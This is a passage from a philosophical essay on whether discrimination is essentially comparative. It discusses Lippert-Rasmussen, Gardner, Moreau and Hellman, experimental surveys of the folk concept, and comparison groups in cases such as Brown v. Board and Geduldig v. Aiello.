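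Lippert-Rasmussen writes in *Born Free and Equal?* that one cannot discriminate against some people "unless there are others who receive (or who would receive) better treatment", and Altman endorses this passage. Lippert-Rasmussen contrasts discrimination with lying and hurting. A man who lies to everyone he meets still lies to each of them. But if a Muslim tenant accuses a landlord of discrimination, the landlord can clear himself by showing that he would have treated anyone else at least as badly.

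If discriminating means treating some people worse than others, then the disadvantage is relative to how the others are treated, not to a fixed scale of good and bad treatment. An act can therefore benefit a person and still discriminate against her.

Altman's example is Harvard's quota on Jewish students in the early twentieth century. Jewish applicants were better off with a chance to compete for a place than without one, but Harvard discriminated against them by giving them a worse chance than Christian applicants. Altman says that Harvard discriminated against *all* its Jewish applicants, which must include those it admitted. They too had to compete under a limit that Christians did not face.

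Altman argues that even a merely relative disadvantage can be serious, because people who have much less education and social status than their fellow citizens are easier for those citizens to dominate, as happened to Black Americans under segregation.

He also separates the relative wrong from another wrong that often accompanies it. Suppose a state provides schools for white children only. If it owes every child an education, it wrongs Black children twice. It withholds something it owes them whatever white children receive, and it discriminates, which does depend on what white children receive. If the state owes nobody an education, only the discrimination remains. (Altman assumes here that white children in the same state are the right comparison group, which is a further question.)

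### A workplace with only women

Sangiuliano tests the comparative view with a workplace where all the employees are women. The employer fires one of them because she is a woman. This seems to be discrimination, but no man kept his job while she lost hers. Her colleagues may have kept theirs, but they are women too, so comparing her with them doesn't show how her sex affected her treatment.

The case is awkward for a definition like Lippert-Rasmussen's, on which X discriminates against Y in relation to some Z who lacks Y's trait, because there is no Z in this workplace. One solution is to ask how the employer would have treated a man in the same job. This is still an interpersonal comparison, meaning a comparison between two people, although one of them is imaginary.

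Sangiuliano, citing the legal philosopher John Gardner, suggests that the relevant comparison may instead be intrapersonal, between how the employer treated this woman and how he would have treated her if she had been a man. He would have kept her on, so he has made her worse off than she would have been without the trait.

In *Discrimination: The Good, the Bad, and the Wrongful*, Gardner (2018) imagines that Robinson Crusoe meets Friday, the only other person on the island, and refuses to work with him because he is black. Friday can't point to a white person with whom Crusoe does work, but Gardner thinks Crusoe still discriminates against him. This would also count as discrimination under Britain's Equality Act 2010, by which a person discriminates if he treats someone less favourably, because of a protected characteristic, than he "treats or would treat others". According to Gardner, someone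 can therefore discriminate against one person without discriminating in favour of anybody else.

Crusoe has nobody else to treat better than Friday. To tell whether he treats Friday "differently", Gardner imagines candidates who are not black but are otherwise as much like Friday as possible, and asks whether Crusoe would work with them. These candidates matter only because they help to reveal why Crusoe turned Friday away. Gardner says that asking whether Crusoe would have worked with Friday "if only he were white" is near enough the same as asking whether Crusoe refused because Friday was black.

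Gardner goes further than Sangiuliano's summary suggests. Sangiuliano locates the disadvantage itself in the comparison between the woman and herself as a man. For Gardner, the comparison is a thought experiment for discovering the employer's reason, and that reason makes the treatment discriminatory. Even an extra day off can be discriminatory if the employer grants it because of some trait, though it is not discrimination *against* the person who gets it.

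This difference matters when a trait was the employer's reason but didn't affect the outcome, as with the woman whom a more senior manager would have fired anyway for leaking trade secrets. She would have been fired even if she were a man, so the intrapersonal comparison shows no disadvantage, but on Gardner's account her employer still discriminated because her sex was his reason. Gardner's account handles this case better, which suggests that the comparison is a usually reliable test for discrimination rather than part of what discrimination is. The test also depends on what else one changes when imagining the woman as a man, which is a separate and large problem.

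### Actual comparators as evidence

If Gardner is right, a complainant doesn't need to find anyone the employer treated better, though it helps if she can. Sangiuliano, drawing on the philosopher Katharina Berndt Rasmussen, points out that an employer's treatment of actual men is evidence of how he would have treated a particular woman had she been a man. For example, if he employs both sexes and has only fired women, he probably would have kept her if she had been a man.

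Like other evidence, a comparison with other employees can mislead. The men who kept their jobs may have had better sales records, in which case their treatment is weak evidence of whether the woman's sex played a part in her firing. Having also fired a man doesn't prove that an employer didn't discriminate, since he may have fired the man for theft and the woman because of her sex.

Sometimes the evidence is enough to show discrimination without a comparator. The Romanian bar had a sign saying "We do not serve Roma", so its refusal to serve the Roma men would have been discrimination even if they had been the only customers all day. In an all-female workplace, a complainant might rely on what the employer said when he fired her, or on how he treated men in a previous business.

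A law should not require an actual comparator, because women would then have the least protection in jobs that only women do. The British statute avoids this by including the words "or would treat".

Indirect discrimination is different because its definition includes a comparison between groups. Gardner quotes the British Sex Discrimination Act 1975, under which a requirement could be indirect discrimination against women only if a considerably smaller proportion of women than men could comply with it.

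Suppose an employer required everyone to be over six feet tall. To see that the rule excludes a larger share of women than men, one has to count how many of each can meet it. Imagining one rejected woman as a man would not reveal this difference. If she is five feet six, she would still be rejected as a man of the same height, and probably even as a man of average height. Gardner's argument therefore removes the need for comparison with other people only in cases of direct discrimination.

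### Réaume's levelling-down objection

The legal scholar Denise Réaume opposes the comparative view for a different reason, which Altman sets out and tries to answer. If discrimination consists in some people having less than others, we can end it either by giving the excluded people what the others have (leveling up) or by taking it away from everybody (leveling down). Réaume argues that on the comparative view both remedies should be equally attractive, other things being equal.

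Plaintiffs in discrimination cases would rather gain a benefit than have it taken away from others. In Réaume's words, "they ask to vote as well, not that voting be abolished". Employees excluded from a pension scheme ask to join it and would not be satisfied if the employer closed it. Réaume thinks that levelling down would make the problem worse, because it would deprive everyone of something they are all entitled to. If she is right, the excluded people were complaining that they lacked the vote rather than that others had it.

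Altman replies that the plaintiffs' requests show only that they know they would be better off if everyone could vote than if nobody could. He agrees that abolishing the vote would typically take from people something they are entitled to. But it doesn't follow that abolishing it would be discrimination, because a government that lets nobody vote wrongs all its citizens without singling any of them out.

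This seems right as an account of what discrimination is. Someone can hold that abolishing the vote for everyone would end the discrimination and still think it a terrible remedy, because other things matter too. Altman's distinction between the two wrongs explains why the voting example is so persuasive. Women without the vote lacked something the state owed them, and they also had less than men. Abolition would end the inequality by denying everyone what the state owes them.

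Pensions are a clearer test, at least where the employer doesn't owe anyone a pension. If he closes a scheme that excluded women, the women gain nothing, but they can no longer complain that he gives them less than he gives men. Réaume's objection is stronger against people who think inequality explains everything wrong with the exclusion.

If nobody can vote, comparing women with men gives the same result as comparing each woman with herself as a man, because she could not vote as a man either.

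However, the employer's reason for levelling down can matter. Suppose he closes the pension scheme because he would rather give nobody a pension than give one to women. The men lose their pensions too, so no actual comparator does better. But he would have kept the scheme for an all-male staff. On Gardner's account, it is hard to see why closing it shouldn't count as discrimination against the women.

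### Discriminating without treating anyone better

Lippert-Rasmussen has since changed his mind about part of the comparative view. On what he calls the Simple View, there must be a comparator whom the discriminator treats better in a similar situation. In *Can Employers Discriminate without Treating Some Employees Worse Than Others?*, he argues that this view is false because it is possible to discriminate without treating anyone, actual or hypothetical, better than the victim. Adding an imaginary man to the all-female workplace would therefore not save the view.

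Suppose a manager despises women for being women and men for being men. He fires a woman because of her sex, and would have fired a man in her job for being a man. He can truthfully say that he would have treated anyone else as badly, which is the defence that Lippert-Rasmussen's earlier book allowed. The intrapersonal comparison doesn't count against him either, since he would also have fired her if she had been a man. Yet he did hold her sex against her, and his willingness to do the same to a man is a poor excuse.

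Lippert-Rasmussen still accepts that discrimination is essentially comparative in some less simple way. One way that would work in the manager's case is to compare how he treated the woman with how he would have treated her if he had ignored her sex. This comparison doesn't require that any man, real or imagined, was treated better, or that she would have been treated better if she were a man.

The Simple View appeals to relational egalitarians, who believe that people should relate to one another as equals, because it implies that discriminators fail to do so. If Lippert-Rasmussen is right, however, someone can discriminate without treating anyone better, and may still relate to others as equals on a natural understanding of the phrase. The manager, for instance, has the same contempt for everybody. Lippert-Rasmussen argues that such discrimination still violates the moral impulse behind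 relational egalitarianism, and he proposes revising the ideal to rule it out.

### Testing ordinary usage

Most philosophers who define discrimination say they are describing the ordinary concept. *What is the folk concept of discrimination?* (Lippert-Rasmussen, Serritzlew and colleagues, 2024) reports the first experimental test of whether people without philosophical training think discrimination requires a comparator. Simone Sommer Degn, one of the researchers, describes the experiment's design in her dissertation, *Discrimination of the People, by the People, against the People* (2023).

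The polling company YouGov recruited 2,024 people in Denmark, a sample representative of the population by sex, age, education and region. Each participant read two short fictional cases, or vignettes, one about ethnicity and hiring at a school and the other about gender and promotion in an organisation. The researchers wrote eight versions of each vignette and assigned them at random. Some versions included a comparator and others did not, though a version without one could still mention another person who had not applied. The researchers also varied whether this other person and the decision-maker belonged to the same group as the unsuccessful candidate. In the ethnicity vignettes, names indicated whether someone was of Danish or immigrant background. Participants then rated how much they agreed that the decision was discriminatory, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

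The researchers had registered four predictions in advance. The table shows which version they expected participants to find more discriminatory, and whether participants did.

| Expected to seem more discriminatory | Than | Ethnicity | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| A comparator | No comparator | No, the reverse | No, the reverse |
| A comparator from another group | A comparator from the candidate's own group | Yes | Yes |
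| A decision-maker from another group | A decision-maker from the candidate's own group | Yes | No difference |
| Comparator and decision-maker both from another group | Only one of them from another group | Yes | Yes |

The reversal in the top row surprised the researchers. If people thought discrimination required a comparator, they should have been less willing to see it without one, but they were more willing. The other person's group also mattered. Participants were more likely to see discrimination against a minority candidate if the vignette mentioned someone from the majority, even someone who was not a comparator because they had not applied for the job.

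Lippert-Rasmussen and colleagues consider three explanations for this pattern. Participants may have assumed that every detail in a vignette was relevant, or they may have filled in the story from their background beliefs. The researchers are most convinced by the third explanation, that merely mentioning a contrasting group makes people think of discrimination. This accounts well for the effect of the person who had not applied, but it is less clear that it accounts for the reversal. Perhaps participants saw an innocent explanation when a rival succeeded, because the rival may have been the better candidate, but saw no such explanation when an employer turned down the only applicant. If so, they were using the comparator as evidence, as one would expect on Gardner's account.

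The experiment does not show that most people see discrimination where there is no comparator. The researchers measured which versions participants found *more* discriminatory, and many participants didn't find any version discriminatory. One gender version, in which the decision-maker and the comparator both belonged to the other sex, had an average rating of 2.73, slightly below the neutral midpoint of 3. Five of the eight gender versions averaged below 2.5, as did one of the eight ethnicity versions. Degn acknowledges that if participants strongly reject one description and mildly reject another, it is odd to conclude that the second fits their concept of discrimination. She recommends also checking whether a majority would call the act discriminatory.

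The results also bear on only one form of the comparative view, which requires a comparator in the situation itself. A participant who thought that the school discriminated against its only applicant may well have been imagining that it would have hired a Dane. Lippert-Rasmussen's earlier view allowed this kind of comparison with a hypothetical person, and it is close to the thought experiment that Gardner recommends. So the experiment is evidence against requiring an *actual* comparator, but it can't show that ordinary people make no comparison at all.

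Degn found much higher agreement in a separate study of 1,487 Americans. Writing as Simone Sommer, she reports some of its results in *X-phi og begrebsanalyse i politisk teori* (2026), an introduction to experimental philosophy. In one vignette, a female shop manager prefers not to work with men because she thinks they are less efficient, and she leaves their applications unread and never invites them to an interview. The vignette mentions no woman who got a job, but 98 per cent of the 190 people who read it agreed that her conduct was discriminatory. When the manager was a man who ignored women's applications, the average rating was 6.52 out of 7.

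The American vignettes described what the manager thought of the other sex, whereas the Danish ones gave only the outcome. Degn suggests that this may be why the Americans were much more likely to see discrimination. That would fit Gardner's view that the reason matters more than the comparator. But the two studies also differed in country and language, and losing a promotion may seem less serious than not getting a job. These results therefore don't show how much of the gap is due to the manager's attitude. An experiment would have to vary the attitude and the comparator separately to find out.

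In two experiments and two studies of text collections, Willemsen, Degn and colleagues (2024) found that people no longer use "discrimination" as a purely descriptive word. This makes the ratings harder to interpret, because a participant who agrees that a decision was discriminatory may be expressing disapproval as well as classifying it. If turning down the only applicant seems especially harsh, participants could rate it as more discriminatory for that reason alone.

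*The Comparative Status Hypothesis* (2025), an article in social psychology, argues that the person who benefits from a decision influences whether people see it as discrimination, as do the discriminator and the victim, and that earlier research largely neglected the beneficiary. This agrees with the Danish finding that a comparator's group matters. But a beneficiary can influence the judgment without being necessary for it. *Social dominance orientation and perceptions of gender discrimination* (2026), which reports four studies with 1,300 participants, explains judgments of discrimination by perceived departures from a prescriptive standard. If that is right, people may sometimes compare what happened with what they think should have happened, rather than with how somebody else fared.

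Philosophers disagree about how much weight ordinary usage deserves. Degn thinks philosophers should give the definition closest to it "squatter's rights" and keep it until someone shows that it is defective. Godman (2025), in *On the Very Concept of Discrimination*, argues that key concepts such as discrimination should have stable public acceptance, and that this matters more than acceptance of the principles that use them. But a popular definition can still be confused, and the manager who despises both sexes is a problem for the Simple View regardless of what most Danes would say about him.

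Degn suggests that a comparator may be a prototypical feature of discrimination rather than a necessary one. People would then think first of cases in which someone else was treated better, but would also recognise discrimination where nobody was. She proposes interviews, or vignettes set on an unfamiliar planet without the usual social groups, to reduce the influence of background beliefs. Researchers at Aarhus University plan further tests that build on the 2024 experiment. They caution that people's survey answers about hypothetical situations don't always match how they would respond in real life.

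## Does the reason discrimination is wrong decide which comparison matters?

Two people can agree that an employer discriminated against a woman by firing her, but disagree about why it was wrong. One objects that the firing cost her an income, which calls for comparing her life with and without the firing. The other objects that the employer cared less about her interests than he would have cared about a man's, which calls for comparing his concern for her with his concern for men.

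In *A Pluralist Answer to the Question of Inequality*, a chapter of her book *Faces of Inequality* (2020), the legal philosopher Sophia Moreau argues that scholars keep disagreeing about the right comparison because different wrongs require different comparisons. On her view, we have to know what the wrong consists in to tell whether somebody acted wrongly, and the comparison that shows they discriminated isn't enough.

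### Harm to the victim

On a harm-based account, discrimination is wrong because it makes people worse off than they would otherwise have been. Lippert-Rasmussen defended such an account in *Born Free and Equal?*. His baseline is "some suitable alternative situation" without the discrimination. Slavny and Parr (2015) quote and criticise this formulation in *Harmless Discrimination*.

This comparison is intrapersonal, but it compares the woman's actual life with her life without the discrimination, not with her life as a man. By this comparison, she is harmed even when the manager who despises both sexes fires her, because she would otherwise have kept her job.

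One must also decide how much of the fired woman's life to compare. If she soon finds a better-paid job, her disadvantage is local but not global. Sangiuliano points out that if the local loss that makes the firing discrimination also makes it wrong, then all discrimination is by definition wrong in at least one respect. The philosopher Shu Ishida avoids this result by counting only global harm. Another way to avoid it is to count only further local harms, such as humiliation, that aren't part of the definition.

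Lippert-Rasmussen discusses a starker case, in which the head of a German university in the 1930s refuses to promote a lecturer for being Jewish. The lecturer has to leave for America, where his life goes far better than it would have gone at home. He has therefore lost nothing overall compared with what would have happened otherwise. Lippert-Rasmussen considers two other baselines, in which, from then on, either nobody discriminates or everybody acts permissibly. The lecturer might have flourished in a Germany like that, in which case emigrating was a loss after all, but we would have to guess how his life would have gone in such a different country.

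Slavny and Parr designed a case in which discrimination seems wrong even though no choice of baseline makes its victims worse off. Helen, an admissions officer at Cambridge, doesn't want to be around students with dark skin. She rejects them but uses her connections to get each of them an extra place at Oxford that they would not otherwise have been offered. The applicants like both universities equally, nobody else loses a place, and Helen hides what she is doing so well that it has no effect on anyone's attitudes. One could still say that losing Cambridge is a local harm, for which Oxford compensates the applicants. Slavny and Parr therefore change the case so that Helen rejects nobody and instead offers the dark-skinned applicants the option of Oxford, which they prefer. The applicants now gain in every respect, but Helen still seems to wrong them.

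Slavny and Parr accept that harm makes discrimination worse, but deny that harm is always what makes discrimination wrong. They add that most people could tell Helen acts wrongly before hearing what happened to the applicants.

### Berndt Rasmussen's repair

Sangiuliano applies the same test to the fired woman. She finds a better job, the employer convinces everyone that he fired her for poor performance, and nobody ever learns his real reason. The firing doesn't affect the position of women in general. If the firing was wrong, something other than a loss of well-being must explain why.

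The philosopher Katharina Berndt Rasmussen wants to keep harm central to the explanation. She begins with an intrapersonal comparison between the victim's actual level of well-being and the level the victim would have had in the relevant alternative. She recognises that this comparison gives the wrong result in some cases, and blames the usual concept of harm, on which only well-being counts. She thinks dropping the comparison would create other problems, so she keeps it but also compares *ways of being treated*. On this broader concept, the employer harmed the woman because he treated her worse than he would have in the relevant alternative, even though her life went better as a result.

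Her repair gives the right verdict on the secret firing, but the repaired account may no longer be a harm account in the ordinary sense. If being the object of a hostile attitude is itself a harm, the attitude seems to be what explains the wrong. Sangiuliano suspects that the extra category of harm is ad hoc. Slavny and Parr similarly object that a concept of harm broad enough to include every affront to a person's dignity would absorb all the rival accounts instead of answering them.

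Other defenders of harm accounts do not revise the concept of harm. Lippert-Rasmussen suggests that a truly harmless act of discrimination may be permissible, and that it troubles people because of the discriminator's bad character. Slavny and Parr reply that this relies on a general principle, that a person's intentions never affect whether an act is permissible, which has strange implications in other cases. For example, if criminals threaten to kill a woman's family unless she robs a post office, the principle implies that her robbery is permissible even if she does it purely for the thrill.

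Richard Arneson suggests that discrimination may be wrong because it breaks a rule that does more good than harm when people follow it consistently. This requires a different comparison, between a society that follows the rule and one in which people decide case by case. On this view, the employer acted wrongly if the first society suffers less harm, whatever happened to the woman he fired.

### Harm to groups that are already badly off

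Lippert-Rasmussen's full account gives extra weight to the interests of people who are worse off and of people who are more deserving, as Hellman explains in her review of his book. Philosophers call giving extra weight to the worse off "prioritarianism". Arneson holds a similar view.

Suppose one employer fires a woman for being a woman and another fires a man for being a man. Both lose the same salary and take equally long to find new work. If we compare each person's life only with how it would otherwise have gone, the two firings are equally harmful. On the prioritarian version, the first is worse if women are worse off than men in that society, because it adds to a disadvantage that many other acts have already produced. To apply this version, an investigator would need to know how women and men fare across the whole society, not only in each firm.

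This version explains why discrimination against a disadvantaged group seems especially bad, and why affirmative action seems different from ordinary discrimination. But a single firing hardly changes the position of half the population, so it is hard to see how that effect makes the employer's act wrong. Some philosophers also think that the state, not individual employers, is responsible for justice between groups.

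We must also choose whether priority goes to individuals who are badly off or to members of disadvantaged groups. If the fired woman is rich and the fired man is poor, his dismissal is worse on the first view, and hers is worse only on the second.

### Disrespect

Helen's conduct is easier to explain if discrimination is wrong because it is disrespectful. Larry Alexander originally argued that discriminators act wrongly when they act on a false belief that the victim, or anyone in the victim's group, has inferior moral worth. As Sangiuliano notes, such a belief can take two forms. An employer may think that women have less worth than men, or simply that women have less worth than they really do, which makes no reference to men.

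Lippert-Rasmussen objects that the falsity of the belief makes little difference. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that animals and humans have equal moral status. One scientist falsely believes that animals matter less and performs painful experiments on them. Another knows that animals matter equally and performs the same experiments. The first scientist doesn't seem more disrespectful than the second.

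Eidelson (2015), in *Discrimination and Disrespect*, considers how the discriminator deliberates, not what he believes. Respecting someone as an equal means trying to find out what her interests are, treating them as reasons, and giving them the same weight as other people's unless unequal weight is justified. Both scientists fail to do this, as does the employer who takes a woman's sex as a reason to discount her interest in keeping her job. The relevant comparison is between the weight the employer gave her interests and the weight he gives, or would give, other people's. What happened to her, or to any man, is at most evidence of those weights.

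The manager who despises both sexes shows that this comparison can be read in two ways. He gives women's and men's interests equal weight, but almost none. He respects all his employees if respect only requires weighing their interests equally, but disrespects all of them if it requires giving each person's interests the weight they deserve. Eidelson can take the second reading because his account begins with what a person's moral status requires. He thinks discriminators can fail to respect people's autonomy as well as their equality, and a discriminator can ignore a woman's right to run her own life without treating anyone else better.

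Lawyers have a version of the same dispute. Hellman's *Two Concepts of Discrimination* (2016) finds both ideas in American disputes about equal protection, the constitutional guarantee of equality before the law. On one conception, a law discriminates wrongfully only if it fails to treat people as equals. On the other, a law discriminates wrongfully if it fails to treat an individual as she is entitled to be treated, however others are treated. Kenneth Simons replied in *Discrimination is a Comparative Injustice*, and Hellman answered in *Defending Two Concepts of Discrimination* that his main criticism rested on a confusion. The manager's case suggests that she is right to keep the two conceptions apart, because they give opposite verdicts on him.

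Disrespect accounts have critics too. In *No Disrespect*, Thomsen (2023) argues that the idea that disrespect reflects badly on a person's character explains the intuitions behind these accounts equally well. He also points out that people can do the right thing for the wrong reasons. Someone who saves a drowning stranger in the hope of a reward has not acted wrongly, so defenders of disrespect accounts need to explain why a bad reason would make an otherwise permissible firing wrong. Scanlon generally thinks that reasons don't affect permissibility, but he treats discrimination as an exception.

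In *Wrongful Discrimination Without Equal, Basic Moral Status*, Lippert-Rasmussen notes that Peter Singer and others have given strong reasons to doubt that all people are moral equals. If they are right, failing to treat people as equals can't be what makes discrimination wrong, and equal weight would no longer be the standard for comparison. Since this possibility can't be ruled out, Lippert-Rasmussen thinks philosophers should look for an explanation of why discrimination is wrong that would hold even if people aren't moral equals.

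### What the act expresses

Hellman's own theory is that discrimination is wrong when it demeans. An act demeans someone if it expresses that she is not of equal moral worth and the person who does it has power over her. What an act expresses depends on history and convention, not on what the agent was thinking. Firing a woman because of her sex can demean her, since sexists have so often kept women in lower positions at work for that reason. Firing her for the number of syllables in her surname would not express that she is of lesser moral worth.

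Some American states used to offer same-sex couples the same rights and duties as other couples but refused to call their unions marriages. A comparison of legal benefits would show no difference. Critics objected to the message that same-sex couples were inferior. Assessing this objection requires comparing the social standing of gay and straight people and considering what withholding the word "marriage" implies about it. Lippert-Rasmussen replied that such laws may express that gay people's unions are inferior without expressing that gay people are worth less as persons. Hellman called this an insightful criticism.

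Hellman's requirement of power adds a comparison between the discriminator and the victim, which none of the earlier accounts needs. On her theory, an employee who insults her boss because of his religion would not demean him. Moreau doubts that power is necessary. A male student who keeps a female classmate out of his study group because of her sex seems to demean her, though he has no more power than she does.

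Eidelson objects that a demeaning message may not wrong anyone by itself. Suppose a tourist innocently uses a foreign word that turns out to be a slur, and nobody is hurt. The word is demeaning, but it is unclear that the tourist has wronged anyone. If he had hurt somebody, or should have known better, the harm or the carelessness would explain the wrong. Andrea Sangiovanni answers that some harms exist only because of what an act expresses. An employer who holds a woman's sex against her deprives her of recognition as someone whose identity has value, even if she loses nothing else.

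### Moreau's three wrongs

Moreau thinks that all wrongful discrimination fails to treat people as equals, but that it can fail in at least three ways, any one of which is enough to make it wrong.

The first is social subordination, in which one group has less power and authority than another and receives less consideration. Practices that look neutral can contribute to it. *Discrimination, Subordination, and Deliberative Freedom* (Moreau, 2020) gives the example of universities that hold meetings from four to six in the afternoon. The timetable suited professors when nearly all of them were men without childcare duties, and it now forces many women to leave early.

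Another wrong is the denial of deliberative freedom, the freedom to decide how to live without constantly having to consider a trait such as one's race as a drawback. People have a right to this freedom only in some circumstances, because other people's interests also count. The remaining wrong is the denial of a basic good, which is a good that a particular person needs to be, and to be seen as, an equal in her society.

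| Wrong | What one compares | Must others fare better? | Who has a claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social subordination | One group's power, authority and consideration with another's | Yes | Often only the group, to a change in the practice |
| Denial of deliberative freedom | The costs of this trait with the costs of similar traits, and the person's options with and without the trait | Yes | The individual, to redress |
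| Denial of a basic good | What the person has with what she needs to be an equal | No | Each person who lacks the good, to the good itself |

The lack of clean water on Indigenous reserves in Canada involves more than one of these wrongs. One compares Indigenous people with non-Indigenous Canadians to show that this lack helps to subordinate them. Showing that it also denies them a basic good requires considering Indigenous women separately from Indigenous men. The women have a cultural role as keepers of the water, which they can't perform without clean water, so they lack what they need to be equals even within their own communities. Moreau says that what other people have is relevant here but "not dispositive". It helps to show how important a good is in a society, but someone may need a good that most people can do without.

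Moreau still treats discrimination as partly comparative, because she thinks every case of it disadvantages some people relative to others on the basis of a trait. If a government left a random set of citizens without a basic good, it would fail to treat them as equals but would not discriminate against them. In basic-good cases, then, a comparison with others helps to identify the act as discrimination, but the victim's complaint is that she lacks what she needs.

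Deliberative freedom is harder to classify, as a dispute between Moreau and Lippert-Rasmussen shows. Suppose a woman would earn less than a man in every job she could take. Lippert-Rasmussen says that this may be objectionable but can't reduce her deliberative freedom, because every job carries the same cost. Moreau answers that the woman must always be conscious of her sex precisely because she can't escape that cost. Lippert-Rasmussen compares the woman's options with one another, while Moreau compares her position with a man's.

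Moreau's best evidence that denying people deliberative freedom is a separate wrong is a case about a Canadian resort. Its new owner repeatedly said he would prefer ethnically Chinese employees to the existing white ones, because he thought Chinese workers would not demand overtime or holiday pay. Some of the white employees lost their jobs and the rest resigned. A human rights tribunal found that the owner's attitude was largely responsible. White people are not a subordinated group in Canada, and Moreau doesn't think a job at a particular resort is a basic good. So she concludes that the owner wronged the employees by making their race a constant burden.

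Several critics think that her three wrongs are really one. In *Three ways of failing to treat others as equals*, Hellman argues that denying people basic goods or deliberative freedom is a form of subordination. Sangiovanni, in *Discrimination, Pluralism, and Social Subordination*, also denies that deliberative freedom is a distinct ground for objecting to discrimination. When people have to think about a trait of theirs all the time, it is usually because many others in many settings hold it against them, as happens to members of subordinated groups. If the critics are right, comparing groups would be enough in all three cases.

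The resort case makes it hard to believe that subordination is the only wrong. Comparing the power of white and Chinese Canadians would not reveal how the owner wronged his white staff. It is less clear that deliberative freedom explains the wrong, since their race was a burden to them in one workplace and not throughout their lives. Other possible explanations are that the owner harmed them or gave their interests too little weight.

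### Why one comparison is not enough

Lippert-Rasmussen, who had given the harm account its fullest defence, now calls the prospects of explaining the wrong of discrimination by one factor alone "bleak". In *Wrongful Discrimination* he finds that accounts based on harm, disrespect and unequal social relations each explain some standard cases of direct discrimination, but that all of them do less well with indirect discrimination, implicit bias and discrimination by algorithms.

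If he is right, we should not expect one comparison to be correct for every case. In the secret firing, only comparing how the employer weighed the woman's interests and other people's would show what was wrong. Her salary before and after would show a gain, and the position of women relative to men across the country would show no change. In the case of the university meetings, whoever chose the timetable may have had nothing against women, so we have to compare how the hours affect women and men.

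The number of wrongs a theory recognizes doesn't determine how many comparisons it needs, since two wrongs could share a comparison and a single wrong may need more than one. Lippert-Rasmussen (2020), in *Moreau on Discrimination*, questioned how much the label "pluralist" matters, and Moreau agreed that not much depends on it. Lippert-Rasmussen's earlier harm account used two comparisons, one with how the victim's life would have gone and another with how well off other people are. But he applied the same factors to every case, while Moreau's theory requires first finding out which wrong is at issue.

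The comparisons can also support opposite decisions. Some French towns banned dwarf-tossing, an entertainment in which people throw a person with dwarfism. Manuel Wackenheim, who earned his living this way, complained to the UN Human Rights Committee that prejudice had left him with no other work. Moreau accepts that the practice encourages the public to see people with dwarfism as toys, so comparing their social standing with other people's supports the ban. But the ban may have denied Wackenheim a basic good, because he needed a job to be an equal. Moreau thinks the towns may have wronged someone whatever they did, and that the two wrongs have no fixed weights by which to decide between them.

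## Who belongs in the comparison group?

Relative disadvantage can only be judged against a comparison group. If an employer fires a woman for her sex, the obvious comparison is with men, but one must still specify whether these are men who did the same job, men with the same record, or men at the firm next door. Where the evidence is statistical, one must also decide which pool of people to count. Judges have often had to choose between comparison groups that would have led to opposite verdicts.

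### Kansas and South Africa

In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), the US Supreme Court ruled that racial segregation in public schools was unconstitutional. Altman imagines someone defending Kansas, where Black citizens had sued, by saying that it treated Black people no worse than South Africa did under apartheid. He says that even if this was true, Kansas still discriminated, because the right comparison group was white citizens, not Black South Africans. Similarly, Baumann and Rumberger say that nobody can refute a charge of sex discrimination in the German labour market by pointing to how women fare in the Saudi one.

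Both of these comparisons are faulty because they include people from another country and because everyone in them has the same trait. Comparing Black pupils in Kansas with Black South Africans, or even with Black pupils in Ohio, can't show what difference race made in Kansas.

Altman's remarks about Norway show that choosing a comparison group from another country is a mistake in itself. Norwegians may have had a better education than even white people in the American South. If so, Black pupils in the South were worse off than white Norwegians, but that gap isn't what made segregation discriminatory.

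He argues that "normative principles" determine the comparison group, so it depends on what people owe one another, not on who resembles whom. An American state must give its Black citizens an education no worse than it gives its white citizens, but it has no duty to match the schools of Norway. The comparison group therefore usually belongs to the same society as the disadvantaged group, or at least lives under the same overarching political structure. The risk of domination by better-educated fellow citizens is another reason to compare people within a society, since Norwegians had little to do with Americans and posed little threat to them.

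Altman then raises a hard case for his rule. In a globalised world, people in rich countries may be able to dominate people in poor ones, so he thinks we must "seriously consider the possibility" that children in poor countries suffer discrimination when they can't get the education that is routine in rich countries.

His two considerations conflict here. These children don't share a political structure with children in rich countries, but the risk of domination may be real. If shared government matters only as a rough sign of who can dominate whom, the comparison group should grow as countries become more entangled. If it matters in itself, the children aren't being discriminated against, though they may suffer a grave injustice.

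It is also unclear who would be discriminating. Lippert-Rasmussen's definition requires one agent who treats Y worse than Z. Kansas ran schools for both Black and white children, but no single agent runs the schools of both Norway and Chad. An aid agency that funded schools in two countries and gave less to one because of its people's race would clearly fit the definition. So would a government that excluded foreign students because of their race. Without such an agent, the Chadian children's situation looks more like global injustice than discrimination.

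One simple rule is that the comparison group consists of people whom the same agent treats, or would treat, differently. The rule works for employers, since a woman's complaint against her boss doesn't depend on how other firms treat men. But it would be too narrow if it let governments escape comparison by dividing their responsibilities, as a Canadian child welfare case shows.

### Pregnant women and "nonpregnant persons"

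Most people who go to court live under the same government as the people they compare themselves with, so Altman's rule of thumb about political structures leaves several possible comparison groups.

California ran an insurance scheme for employees temporarily unable to work. Employees paid one per cent of their salary, up to $85 a year, and could claim weekly benefits for most illnesses and injuries, but not for normal pregnancy and childbirth. In *Geduldig v. Aiello* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three that this exclusion was not unconstitutional discrimination. Four women had sued, but by then the state had paid the three whose pregnancies had involved complications, leaving only the claim of Jacqueline Jaramillo, who had had a normal pregnancy.

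Justice Potter Stewart, writing for the majority, wrote in a footnote that the scheme divided people into "pregnant women and nonpregnant persons". The first group contains only women, but the second contains both sexes, so in his view the exclusion didn't distinguish by sex. He added that the scheme covered no risk for men that it didn't also cover for women. Another footnote compared women as a group with men as a group. Women paid about 28 per cent of the contributions and received about 38 per cent of the benefits.

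Justice William Brennan, dissenting, compared the disabilities for which men and women could claim compensation. Men could claim for every disability, including those that affect only or mainly men, such as prostate operations and gout, while women could claim for all but one that only women have. He concluded that the state was discriminating by sex because it applied different rules to women and men.

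The choice of comparison also determined how good California's reasons had to be. The majority saw no distinction by sex, so it required only a rational basis for the exclusion, and keeping the scheme cheap and self-supporting was enough. Brennan thought that a distinction by sex required a compelling reason, and that saving money was not one. The state estimated that covering normal pregnancy would cost over $100 million a year. The trial court had calculated that workers could meet the cost by contributing about 0.364 per cent more of their salary, with a higher maximum annual contribution.

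Stewart's first comparison does little to show that a rule isn't discriminatory, because almost any rule that affects only some members of a group leaves the others on the favoured side. A shop that turned away women in headscarves could equally say that it separated people with headscarves from people without, and that the second group included many Muslims.

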